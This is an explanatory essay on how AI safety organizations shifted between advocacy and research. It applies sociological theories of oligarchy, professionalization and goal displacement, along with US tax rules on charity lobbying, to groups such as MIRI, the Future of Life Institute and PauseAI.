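# How AI safety institutions changed as advocacy groups became research organizations

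## Advocacy groups, research institutes and the organizations of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Charities, university centers, campaign groups, government institutes and teams inside AI companies all work on it. Since the first of these organizations opened in 2000, several have changed their names, split in two or switched to a different kind of work, and a few have gone from research to public campaigning. Sociologists have studied similar changes in older movements for about a century, and they have theories about what a group risks when it hires professionals and finds large donors. Whether those theories fit AI safety depends partly on what kind of organizations these were at the start.

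The field of AI safety grew up around the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Technical work now also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), while governance work deals with laws, standards and disclosure. AI ethics, a neighboring field, gained strength as AI systems already in use began to cause visible harm, and its researchers write more about fairness, privacy and accountability. Critics have faulted AI safety for its narrow technical outlook and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation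 to decide how to do the most good. Bo and colleagues note that safety researchers have since broadened their work, but the two fields remain largely separate.

### What each type produces, and for whom

The sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy define a movement organization as a formal organization that "identifies its goals with the preferences of a social movement or ..." and tries to achieve those goals (cited in Andrews and Edwards, 2004, *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*). It typically recruits participants and organizes petitions and marches to apply pressure. Supporters of the cause supply the money and much of the labor, and the organization needs their continued approval.

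An advocacy group works mainly to persuade the public, officials or companies to change what they do. It produces arguments, press coverage and draft laws, and it meets with legislators. Its money usually comes from donors and foundations, and sometimes from members. It needs to be heard by people who can act on its demands. Andrews and Edwards add that the change must conflict with somebody else's interests or values, so a group that asks for something nobody opposes is doing public education rather than advocacy.

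A research institute mainly produces findings, which foundations, governments, universities and companies pay for. Its standing depends on whether experts believe those findings, so it loses credibility it needs if its peers catch it exaggerating a danger, while a campaign that does the same may still win its vote.

Zald and McCarthy define a movement organization by whose goals it serves, so an advocacy group or a research institute can also be one. In practice, most organizations mix the types. The Children's Defense Fund, a US charity founded in 1973, has no membership and uses paid staff to study children's needs, evaluate programs and lobby in Washington. *Replacing Members with Managers?* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) treats it as the prototype of the professional Washington advocate. The Center for AI Safety runs technical research, trains researchers and argues for safety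 standards. The Future of Life Institute gives research grants and campaigns for regulation. The word "activism" doesn't separate the types either, because *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counts founding new fields and organizations as a form of activism, so opening a research center can qualify as a political act.

Andrews and Edwards treat membership and tactics as matters of degree. They also propose measuring how far a group has moved inside the political system by its routine dealings with powerful actors, such as foundation funding or joint work with corporations and officials. An AI safety institute that depends on foundation grants and tests models for the companies that build them would score high on this measure, regardless of how it describes itself.

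A lack of members is not a sign of decline either. Walker and colleagues examined decades of listings in a directory of US associations and found that memberless advocacy groups had not grown as a share of the total since the 1960s. In the peace, women's and human rights movements, membership groups provided a foundation for the professional ones.

### What US tax law permits

In the United States, tax law affects the choice between research and advocacy. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities, including scientific and educational ones, from income tax, and their donors can deduct what they give. In return, a charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities, and it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. Congress added the lobbying limit in 1934 and the campaign ban in 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Tax-Exempt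 Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025).

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to contact them. The definition generally excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested and communication with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. It may also exclude nonpartisan analysis and research. A charity that publishes a study of AI risks, briefs a regulator and testifies at a committee's invitation therefore probably uses none of its lobbying allowance.

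By default, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges a charity's lobbying by all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers put in, and applies no fixed percentage. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead. The formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's spending on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. Chung explains that only a quarter of the allowance, or $62,500 in this case, may go to appeals to the public. The ceiling takes effect at $17 million of spending, so a charity with a budget of $100 million may spend only 1% of it on lobbying. Private foundations cannot choose this test and generally pay a 20% tax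 on any lobbying expenditure, which gives large donors a reason to prefer research.

Charities may not back candidates at all. Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, they may hold candidate forums or register voters only if they favor nobody. Religious groups are challenging the limits on churches in court, and in September 2026 the Justice Department told an appeals court that it largely agreed with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026).

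A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization can make lobbying its primary activity, and it may take part in election campaigns as long as they are not its primary activity. However, donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Many groups therefore run two organizations, a 501(c)(4) to lobby and a separate 501(c)(3) to collect deductible gifts for their other work. The Supreme Court pointed to that arrangement in 1983 when it upheld the limit on lobbying by 501(c)(3) groups in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. It is wise to set up the pair early, because the IRS warns that a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying may not then qualify as a 501(c)(4).

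### A short chronology, 2000 to 2026

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the founding years of most of the main organizations, and Belfield gives dates for the events of 2015 to 2017.

| Year | Organizations and events |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
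| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference on safe and beneficial AI (January); OpenAI, at first a nonprofit laboratory (December) |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley; Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits |
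| 2017 | Asilomar conference and its AI principles |
| 2018–2019 | Centre for the Governance of AI; Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown |
| 2021 | Anthropic, an AI company; Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, both nonprofits for technical research |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety; Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI |
| 2023 | PauseAI and ControlAI, campaign groups; METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States |
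| 2024 | Closure of the Future of Humanity Institute; MIRI's turn from research to advocacy |
| 2025 | LawZero, a research nonprofit under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| 2026 | Heavy spending by AI safety political committees in the US midterm elections |

The committees of 2026 are mostly super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. This kind of spending is the one activity wholly closed to charities. Leading the Future, a super PAC hostile to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that safety committees had become a major funding force by mid-October 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the spending of AI safety and "AI populist" committees at $44.4 million by November 6, and the industry side's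 at $27.9 million.

### Did advocacy groups become research organizations?

The shift from advocacy to research happened only in part in AI safety, because few of its organizations began as mass-membership campaigns. The 2025 tally lists 70 technical organizations and 45 others, nine of which it classes as advocacy. Those nine have about 79 of the 489 full-time posts at the non-technical organizations. Only two of them, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, were founded before 2022.

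The count is rough. Its author found the organizations with the help of an AI search tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. Commenters objected that the list misses many Chinese institutes and university researchers. Apart Research appears twice, and the AI Futures Project counts as advocacy although its best-known product is a forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*. More fundamentally, the categories describe what organizations were doing in 2025, which may differ from what they set out to do. MIRI has two entries, one as a research body that ran from 2000 to 2024 and another as an advocacy group founded in 2024. The Center for AI Safety also has two, with five posts in each table.

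Individual histories are a better guide to origins. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research began as research groups. The Future of Life Institute is closer to a movement-builder. Its early conferences, open letters and grants drew established scientists to the subject, and the letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference gathered more than 8,000 signatures. MIRI moved toward advocacy after years of mathematical research. PauseAI, which organizes protests and asks governments to halt AI development, is the closest to a classic campaign group, and it was founded 23 years after the Singularity Institute. Professionals came first in AI safety, whereas membership groups prepared the way for them in the movements that Walker and colleagues studied.

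### What a new name, a spin-off or a new strategy can show

Evidence about an organization's aims comes mostly from three sorts of event. A renaming is the easiest to date but provides the weakest evidence. It shows how leaders want outsiders to see them, and perhaps which audience they now care about most, but the work may have changed years earlier or may not change at all. Names can even mislead about whether a group has members. Walker and colleagues used words such as "committee" and "foundation" to help identify groups without members, but the Freedom to Read Foundation and the Citizens' Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms both turned out to have them.

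In a spin-off, part of an organization becomes a separate legal body. Staff, money and property move, so a spin-off takes more effort than a change of name and is better evidence that the organization has really changed. It shows that leaders thought two activities would do better apart. Their reasons are harder to determine, since lobbying rules, a wish to look impartial, investors' demands and a quarrel among the staff can all lead to the same legal documents.

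People can interpret the same change very differently, as they did with Ought, a charity for alignment research. In September 2023, Ought spun off Elicit, an AI research assistant, as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit and transferred most of its staff there. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, a 2026 post by a contractor who had spent weeks mapping the field, likens this to theft from the charity's donors. A commenter, a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that Ought had spent about $10 million in its lifetime, had recovered $8 million by selling its Elicit shares, and could now spend that money on its mission. Both were guessing at what the donors felt, and neither reports having asked them. The transaction alone doesn't show whether Ought abandoned its purpose or found a better way to serve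 it.

A change of strategy, meaning a lasting shift in what the staff do and what the budget pays for, is the kind of change most closely tied to an organization's conduct. It is good evidence of what leaders now think will work, but it does not establish what they want. An institute that gives up mathematics for lobbying may have lost interest in its original problem, or it may have the same goal and have concluded that the mathematics will come too late. Distinguishing between these explanations requires budgets, staff lists and, above all, what the leaders wrote before the change, because by the time they announce it they have a reason to justify their decision.

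## What theories of social movements predict

Budgets, staff lists and old memos can show that an organization changed course, but judging the change is easier with some idea of what usually happens to campaigning organizations as they grow older and richer. The oldest theory on the subject, which is about a political party, is pessimistic.

### The Weber-Michels model

The sociologist Robert Michels studied the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), the first socialist party in the world with a million members. He had been active in it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), and he knew its people and literature well. The SPD was a good case to study because it wanted democracy for the whole of society. If even this party ended up under the control of a few officials, other organizations were unlikely to avoid the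 same outcome.

Michels, in *Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties* (1911), starts from the premise that a class needs an organization to press its claims on society. A large organization has accounts to keep, meetings to arrange and newspapers to publish. Hundreds of thousands of members cannot do that work together, so the party hires full-time officials. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* adds that Michels thought the mass of members incompetent to run such a body and in need of guidance from above. Members were supposed to control their leaders through delegate conferences, but the officials knew the rules and the files, and most members did not.

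The officials then acquire interests that the members don't share. A metalworker who becomes a party secretary earns more and rises socially, and typically stops being working class in any real sense, a point on which Jacobin agrees with Michels. He prefers caution, because a reckless strike or a failed uprising could bring the police down on the party, and he would lose his office and salary. Over time the leaders come to treat the party as an end in itself, though they had built it as a means to revolution. Michels summarized this as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," which became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

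Max Weber, another founder of sociology, argued that a movement often begins around a charismatic person, and that rules and offices take over when that person goes. In *Social Movement Organizations*, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (1966) combined this with Michels's account and called the result the Weber-Michels model. In this model, as an organization gains an economic and social base and loses its first leader, it becomes bureaucratic and accommodates itself to the society around it.

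The model combines three changes that need not happen at the same time. First, power passes to a small group. Second, the organization's goals become more conservative, meaning closer to what most people already accept, whether or not that is right-wing. Third, the organization comes to work mainly on maintaining itself, including its funds and membership, rather than on its original aim.

Only part of Michels's argument applies to AI safety. He described officials who took over a democracy, but a research institute with a founder, a board and no members was never democratic, and a few people held power from the start. Being small doesn't prevent a few people from controlling a group either. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued that informal groups have leaders too, and that leaders whom nobody acknowledges may answer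 to nobody. So if a handful of people run an AI safety organization, that doesn't show it has declined. Michels's argument about salaries and positions does apply, because somebody who makes a living from an institute has a reason to want it to continue, even if its original program stops making sense.

Michels relied mainly on the SPD, but also drew examples from socialist parties and trade unions in other European countries. Even according to the critique in Jacobin, large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. But a tendency is much weaker than a law, because it leaves open how often the change happens and under what conditions.

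### Zald and Ash's revision

The best-known attempt to find those conditions began as Ash's answer to an exam question in Zald's 1963 seminar on social movements. The question asked for three or four propositions suggested by the class discussions, with reasons. When Zald read her answer, he thought the two of them could turn it into an article, as he and Ash (later Garner) recall in Garner and Zald (2012), *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*. The seminar had spent much of its time on outcomes that the Weber-Michels model leaves out. Organizations can vanish, shrink, grow, split or merge, and some become more radical or more democratic.

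Zald and Ash distinguish three kinds of incentives that keep people in an organization: material incentives, such as wages; solidary incentives, such as friendship and respect; and purposive incentives, the satisfaction of working for something one believes in. Movement organizations depend heavily on purposive incentives. That makes them fragile, because people may leave once the goal looks hopeless or achieved. It also limits how far leaders can stray from the cause, because a group that offers little else would lose its people if it dropped it. A company, by contrast, can change its product and keep its staff as long as it pays them.

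An organization grows or shrinks partly because public interest in its subject rises or falls, whatever its leaders do. These changes affect inclusive organizations, which require little of their members, more than exclusive ones, which require a deep commitment. *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (McCarthy and Zald, 1973) gives the American Civil Liberties Union as an example of an inclusive organization, since most of its members took part only by sending money. Such groups can gain supporters quickly when public sentiment is favorable and lose them just as quickly when it changes.

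Most movements also contain several organizations that compete for the same supporters. If supporters grow impatient and a rival offers bolder tactics, an older organization may have to become bolder too or lose them. Competition can therefore push an organization in the opposite direction from the one Michels predicted.

A group with one narrow aim may well close once it has won, especially if another organization set it up for that purpose. A group with broad aims and supporters of its own is more likely to look for a new goal. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that needed new goals to justify its existence after the defeat of polio. Sociologists call this goal succession, which differs from goal displacement because the old aim has been met. Failure can make an organization's methods look useless, and some of its supporters then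 leave to try more radical ones.

Zald and Ash call a movement "becalmed" when it has neither succeeded nor failed. It has a secure place in society but has stopped growing, and its members have lost much of their fervor and no longer expect to win soon. Zald and Ash think the Weber-Michels model works best for these movements, because the leaders control the jobs and the money, most members are too apathetic to object, and little outside pressure forces a change. McCarthy and Zald later summed up the condition as a routine flow of resources. Many organizations never obtain one and collapse long before they could become complacent.

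On this account, an AI safety institute with dependable grants and little public attention would be more likely to put its own interests first than one that has to respond to sudden public alarm. Parts of the field may have fit this description before 2023 and stopped fitting it afterward, even though the number of organizations and their budgets kept growing.

When members are apathetic, a small ruling group that is more radical than they are is free to follow its own convictions, and it makes the organization more radical. A movement can also split when a charismatic founder leaves, with the core becoming more moderate and the splinter groups less moderate. Zald and Ash concluded that movements don't inevitably become more conservative or preoccupied with survival.

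The propositions came from the literature on national, established organizations. Other researchers later tested nine of them against two anti-pornography campaigns run by small, newly formed groups, using observation, interviews and a history of each campaign. The propositions generally held up, and the researchers attributed the exceptions to the leaders' outlook, the specificity of the goals and the kinds of incentives the groups offered. This is useful support for applying the propositions to AI safety organizations, most of which have also been small and new. But two campaigns against the same target are a small sample, and the researchers explained the exceptions afterward, which is easier than predicting them.

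The revised theory also has a weakness, because it allows so many outcomes that almost any change can be made to fit. If an organization becomes milder, the change can be attributed to public sentiment, and if it becomes more radical, to competition with its rivals. The theory is informative only if researchers first identify a condition, such as a measured rise in public concern, and then look at what the organizations did.

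### Movements run by professionals

Michels and his successors assumed that a movement begins with people who have a grievance. In their account, these people find one another, leaders emerge, members supply the money and labor, and the movement fades when somebody solves the problem. McCarthy and Zald argued in 1973 that few American movement organizations had ever worked this way. By the 1960s, foundations, churches, government programs and wealthy people were paying for much activism, and a person could make a career of it.

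They called the result a professional social movement and described four features. Its leaders work full time, and much of its money comes from outside the group it claims to represent. It has few or no members, or members only on paper. It presents itself as speaking for a potential constituency. It also tries to influence policy toward that constituency.

McCarthy and Zald's clearest example is the Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition in the United States. Six foundations, the United Auto Workers and an anti-poverty organization funded it. Its professional staff investigated hunger and published a report, which the press covered widely, and CBS broadcast a documentary on the issue. Hungry Americans took no part, and the board didn't need them to. McCarthy and Zald did not accuse the board of misrepresenting them, and thought that many might have joined if anybody had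 asked.

Common Cause, a reform group founded by a former cabinet secretary, had about 108,000 members in 1971 by its own count. It had started with $250,000 from wealthy backers, and its professional staff of about 30 largely decided its positions. A member who disagreed could do little except stop paying the $15 dues.

This kind of organization behaves differently from the SPD. Since the people it serves do not pay for it, it can continue after they get what they wanted, as long as its donors remain satisfied. Its leaders must also persuade donors that a problem exists. McCarthy and Zald suggested that definitions of grievances would expand to match the available funds and staff, and that when a lot of money was available, people would compete for it with increasingly sophisticated accounts of what was wrong. They added that real grievances are always plentiful and that professional groups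 mostly decide which ones receive attention.

McCarthy and Zald also expected professionals who worked for social change to move back and forth between campaign groups, foundations, agencies and universities. Many such people worked in the federal legal services program, which grew from $25 million in 1966 to $42 million in 1969 and by then employed roughly 2,000 lawyers. The ability to change employers weakens Michels's argument in one respect. An SPD official who lost his post might have had to go back to the factory, but a professional with a portable career can find another employer if one fails. The professional therefore has less stake in the survival of any particular organization than in continued funding for the whole field.

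McCarthy and Zald admitted that their argument was partly guesswork. Their claim that professional organizations were becoming more common also looks weaker now, because a later count by Walker and colleagues found no rise in the share of advocacy groups without members.

*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) turned these ideas into hypotheses. They center on "conscience constituents," people who give money or time to an organization but will not benefit directly if it succeeds. Northern white liberals who supported the civil rights movement are the usual example. Conscience constituents tend to be richer than the beneficiaries and to have wide interests, so they may move on to another cause.

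Several of the hypotheses bear on AI safety. They predict that organizations with larger incomes will have more professional staff, and that a bigger field will let people spend whole careers in it. Older organizations will survive a downturn better than new ones because they already have supporters and a track record. In a crowded field, newcomers will choose narrow goals to set themselves apart. For example, the National Welfare Rights Organization presented itself as a group for black welfare recipients partly because other civil rights organizations were already pursuing related goals.

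McCarthy and Zald also assume that movement organizations behave as though survival were their primary goal, reasoning that an organization can pursue other goals only if it survives. They do not test this assumption, though people sometimes cite it as a finding. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* describes some of the article's hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful.

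The professional model fits AI safety much better than the SPD does. Most of the organizations have paid staff, outside funders and few or no members, and they try to shape policy on behalf of people who never appointed them, including people not yet born. The model's distinction between beneficiaries and conscience constituents is hard to apply to donors who expect advanced AI to endanger everybody, themselves included. Unlike the other beneficiaries, though, these donors control the money.

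### What professionals did for the pro-choice movement

In *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg examined what happens when professionals take over a movement that others began. She compared the histories of 13 national and local American organizations that campaigned for legal abortion.

Entrepreneurs start movement organizations, while professionals, who have careers in movement work, maintain them and tend to formalize them. According to *Organizational Issues*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, formalizing involves formal membership lists, voting rules and governance structures. Formal organizations were more stable when conditions were unfavorable. They also moved toward institutional tactics, such as lobbying, and made coalitions easier, because a group with an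 office and a paid representative can more easily attend other groups' meetings.

Staggenborg's book on the same movement, *The Pro-Choice Movement* (1995), follows it through the 1980s. A small group of activists had used the momentum of other 1960s movements to win legal abortion in 1973. Zald and Ash had pointed out that victory is dangerous for a movement. Staggenborg argues that professional leaders and formal structures played an important part in what followed.

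*Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), a study of online activism about abortion, notes that professionalization helped movements survive but was associated with less innovation in tactics and strategy. New tactics came more often from entrepreneurs, including the lone activists common on the antiabortion side. Kleidman (1994) reviewed research on several movements and found that professionals eroded volunteer activism in some cases but had other effects in others.

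Staggenborg's findings allow a more charitable explanation of moderation than Michels offered. A group may take up lobbying because its new staff know how to lobby, without anyone having given up on the goal. Formal structure may also help organizations last, but the causation could run the other way, since organizations that last have more time to acquire formal structure. Thirteen case histories can show which came first in a particular group, but not how much formal structure generally helps groups last.

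A group can also serve its cause directly by surviving. The sociologist Verta Taylor studied American women's rights activism between 1945 and the 1960s, when many people thought the movement had died. Using archives and interviews with 57 women active at the time, she found that small, centralized and exclusive groups had kept the movement going and passed its ideas and contacts on to the next wave. An observer in 1955 might have thought such a group existed only to preserve itself, and it became clear whether the group had lost sight of its goal only when the political climate changed.

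### Does organization tame protest?

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward took a much harsher view of organization. *Poor People's Movements* (1977) examined movements of unemployed workers, industrial workers, black Americans and welfare recipients, and argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes, riots, sit-ins and refusal to follow rules. In their view, this works only when an economic crisis or an electoral realignment has divided the elites. They argued that organizers tend to waste these moments by signing up members, writing constitutions and cultivating officials, and the disruption that frightened the authorities into concessions dies down. A movement therefore loses influence as its organizations grow.

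The claim set off a long argument in the 1980s. *Organizational Issues* summarizes the upshot as that the taming effect is real, but organizations sometimes help groups win, depending on the context, the movement and the organization. Research by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert also complicated the order of events, since protest in the civil rights movement came before most of the outside money.

Piven and Cloward's argument is hard to apply to AI safety because few people marched against AI before 2023, so there was little disruption for organizations to suppress. A milder version of their worry does apply. If organizations focus on reports and meetings while the public is alarmed and politicians are divided, they may miss an opportunity that will not come back. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe what a mass campaign would have achieved in, say, 2016.

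Organizations also take more forms than the ones Michels knew. The sociologist Elisabeth Clemens studied American women's groups between 1890 and 1920. Most of their members could not vote for much of that time. Shut out of party politics, the groups developed other methods, including the combination of public education and lobbying now common in Washington. Research with a political purpose was one way outsiders gained influence, so a movement that takes up research has not necessarily moderated its aims.

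The most direct challenge to Michels comes from trade unions, long a common example of his law. Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, asked how some American unions adopted radical goals and tactics after decades of caution. They compared local unions in northern California that had changed with others that had not. The locals that changed most had staff with experience of activism outside the labor movement, support for change from the parent union, and an internal political crisis that brought in new leaders. These locals organized new workers with tactics that relied heavily on the rank and file.

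So old, bureaucratic organizations can become militant again, but this rarely happens and does not happen by itself. In these unions, it took new people and pressure from above. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization* (2018), which extends Voss and Sherman's model, warns that entrenched union leaders tend to resist such efforts, much as Michels would have expected.

The United Auto Workers later went through something similar. A single caucus controlled the union for over seventy years, as the left-wing site ZNetwork recounts in *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*. The pressure for change came from Justice Department prosecutors, whose 2020 settlement with the union led to a referendum in which 64% of voters chose direct elections for the top officers. The members then voted the caucus out, and the union went on strike against the three big Detroit carmakers.

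An AI safety institute without members has no such route. Its staff may argue and its donors may threaten to leave, but only the board can vote the leaders out. If the institute returns to campaigning, it is more likely because its leaders changed their minds or its funders changed. Voss and Sherman's evidence shows that a reversal is possible, but their explanation may not apply to institutes without members.

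### Six predictions

These theories disagree less often than they seem to, and a single event can fit several of them. If an institute softened its demands a month after receiving a large grant, Michels would point to the jobs the grant pays for, McCarthy and Zald to the donor, and Zald and Ash perhaps to a drop in public concern that month. Comparing the institute with similar ones that didn't receive the grant helps to separate these explanations. Public concern is the better explanation if the others softened their demands too, and money is the better one if only the recipient did. A record of what the leaders believed beforehand also helps, because an honest change of opinion can look the same from outside.

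The table applies the theories to organizations like those in AI safety.

| Prediction | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| When survival and the goal conflict, survival wins (Michels). | Leaders privately conclude that their program cannot work but keep it running to protect jobs and income. | An organization closes, shrinks or turns down money because its goal requires it. |
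| Demands become milder as staff and budgets grow (Weber-Michels model). | Public positions soften after growth, with no new evidence about the problem and no general shift in opinion. | A large, established organization asks for more drastic measures than it did when it was small. |
| Goals and tactics follow public sentiment and rivals (Zald and Ash). | Organizations of different ages and sizes change direction soon after a measured swing in public concern, or copy a rival that is gaining support. | Changes come at times unrelated to public concern or competition. |
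| The problems that organizations work on follow the available money (McCarthy and Zald). | New topics appear after a funder offers money for them and disappear when it stops. | Organizations choose topics before funding exists and keep them after losing it. |
| Formal, professionally run groups last longer and prefer institutional tactics, while founders do most of the inventing (Staggenborg). | Informal groups fold first in lean years, and groups turn from protest to lobbying after they hire professional managers. | Informal groups survive lean years equally well, or professional managers introduce disruptive tactics. |
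| Cautious organizations become militant again only after a crisis brings in new leaders with outside experience (Voss and Sherman). | A return to campaigning follows an internal crisis, a change of leadership and the arrival of experienced activists. | The leaders who built the research program turn the organization to campaigning themselves, without an internal crisis. |

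## Goal displacement and how to tell it from learning

An organization that has lost its purpose and one that has learned something both drop old projects and have an explanation ready. Sociologists call the loss of purpose goal displacement, an idea that owes much to the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), Merton pointed out that a group may care much more about its goals than about the proper means of reaching them, or the reverse. At one extreme, people use any means that will achieve the goal, and at the other, activities that began as means become ends in themselves.

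Goal displacement happens when an organization's procedures, or its own survival, take the place of its original aim. Suppose a charity starts an annual conference to interest scientists in a neglected disease. Ten years later every relevant scientist works on the disease, but the staff still spend half the year on the conference and judge their success by attendance. The conference has replaced the original aim without anyone deciding to give up on the disease. For Michels's party officials, the survival of the party replaced revolution. Goal displacement becomes visible when pursuing the original aim would require something different from following the procedures or protecting the payroll.

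### Other reasons to change course

If a charity hands out bed nets against malaria, and announces that it will fight tuberculosis once malaria disappears from the country, that is goal succession. The term also covers openly adopting a new aim because the old one has become impossible. If the charity replaces nets with a vaccine because the vaccine saves more lives per dollar, it has changed its means and kept its goal. A charity working when doctors blamed malaria on bad air would have had to give up that belief and its ventilation program once they traced the disease to mosquitoes. If the bed-net charity kept handing out nets in places without malaria because donors liked the photographs, that would be goal displacement.

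Sometimes the false belief is about the goal itself. If a group set out to prevent a danger that turns out not to exist, changing its methods won't solve the problem. It can close or openly adopt a new goal.

Management scholars have a related term, mission drift. Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus used it in 2011 to accuse several microfinance organizations, which make small loans to the poor, of turning toward profit. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines drift as a break outsiders perceive between what an organization does and their image of it. Critics can therefore accuse a charity of drift when it has found a better way to serve its goal. They can also miss real goal displacement if the charity keeps up its familiar activities, as the one with the conference did.

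### Why displacement might be expected

The argument for expecting displacement has three premises: an organization's survival and its mission require different things, leaders favor survival when the two conflict, and they then reinterpret the goal to fit their choice.

An organization needs a payroll, donors and a good reputation to survive, but its mission may require it to report an unwelcome finding, quarrel with a donor or close. Most of the time, though, the two sets of needs overlap. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a chapter that draws on the sociologist Philip Selznick, treats the economic and value-laden sides of an organization as deeply intertwined, though in continual tension. This overlap makes conflict less common but doesn't rule it out. What keeps an organization funded can serve its mission for decades, then stop serving it entirely when the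 goal is reached or the staff conclude that it never will be.

It is less certain that leaders then choose survival. Many of them took the job for the cause, and Selznick thought a leader's essential task was to protect an organization's values while meeting its practical needs. *Functions of Dysfunction* (Ashforth and Reingen, 2014) describes a natural food cooperative whose mission contained a tension between idealism and pragmatism. The people there saw the value of both and kept negotiating between them in its daily running. Unlike a donor-funded institute, however, a cooperative answers to its members.

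Members can also punish leaders by leaving. Huffman (1976), in *Voluntary Associations*, surveyed people who had belonged to a Dallas association for people with intellectual disabilities between 1969 and 1974. The results supported a link between goal displacement and the loss of members. But the survey covered only one association, and people who have left a group may be more likely to say that it strayed from its goals.

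The premise about reinterpretation is the hardest to use as evidence, because a reinterpreted goal shows little until one knows what prompted the new interpretation. Leaders seldom announce that they have put payroll ahead of the mission. They are more likely to describe the new work in the language of the old goal, and they may well believe it. Leaders who have honestly learned something use the same language. Founders write a mission statement when they know least about the problem, so a better understanding of the problem ought to change how they read it. Grimes and colleagues similarly argue that drift can make an organization seem less authentic but also more responsive to its surroundings, which may benefit it in the end.

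### Four older organizations

The argument explains how displacement can happen, but only histories of organizations can show whether it did. In *Social Movements*, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald assign several of the best-known histories to an "institutional school," whose members typically studied how one organization's structure and goals changed in response to outside conditions. The school includes Sheldon Messinger's study of the Townsend pension movement, Joseph Gusfield's of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, and Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton's 1963 study of the Young Men's Christian Association.

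Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in 1934 that every American over 60 should receive $200 a month and have to spend it within the month, with a sales tax to fund the payments. Townsend wrote in *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography* that he expected the plan to put two or three billion dollars a month into circulation and revive business. The movement opened an office in Washington to lobby Congress. In 1935 the Social Security Act met part of the movement's aim by providing pensions of at most $85 a month.

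Messinger studied what became of the Townsend organization after its movement lost impetus, because the organized parts of a movement may stay intact long after that point. *Participation and Movement Orientation* (Sklair, 1965) summarizes Messinger's findings. The organization had become preoccupied with holding itself together. It raised money mainly by selling consumer goods, and its meetings had turned into social gatherings. In 1953 a California group declined to re-elect a president who was still vocal about the movement's ideas.

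Selling goods does not alone show displacement, since the profits could have paid for lobbying. The meetings are better evidence. They also complicate Michels's explanation, because ordinary members, who had no salaries to protect, seem to have preferred the company to the cause. The lost election is only an anecdote, though, and members can tire of a club president for many reasons.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began planning for a new goal well before the polio vaccine proved effective in 1955. In 1951 its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, use the foundation's archives to describe this planning. O'Connor recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people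 for the foundation, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health problems. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for choosing a new problem.

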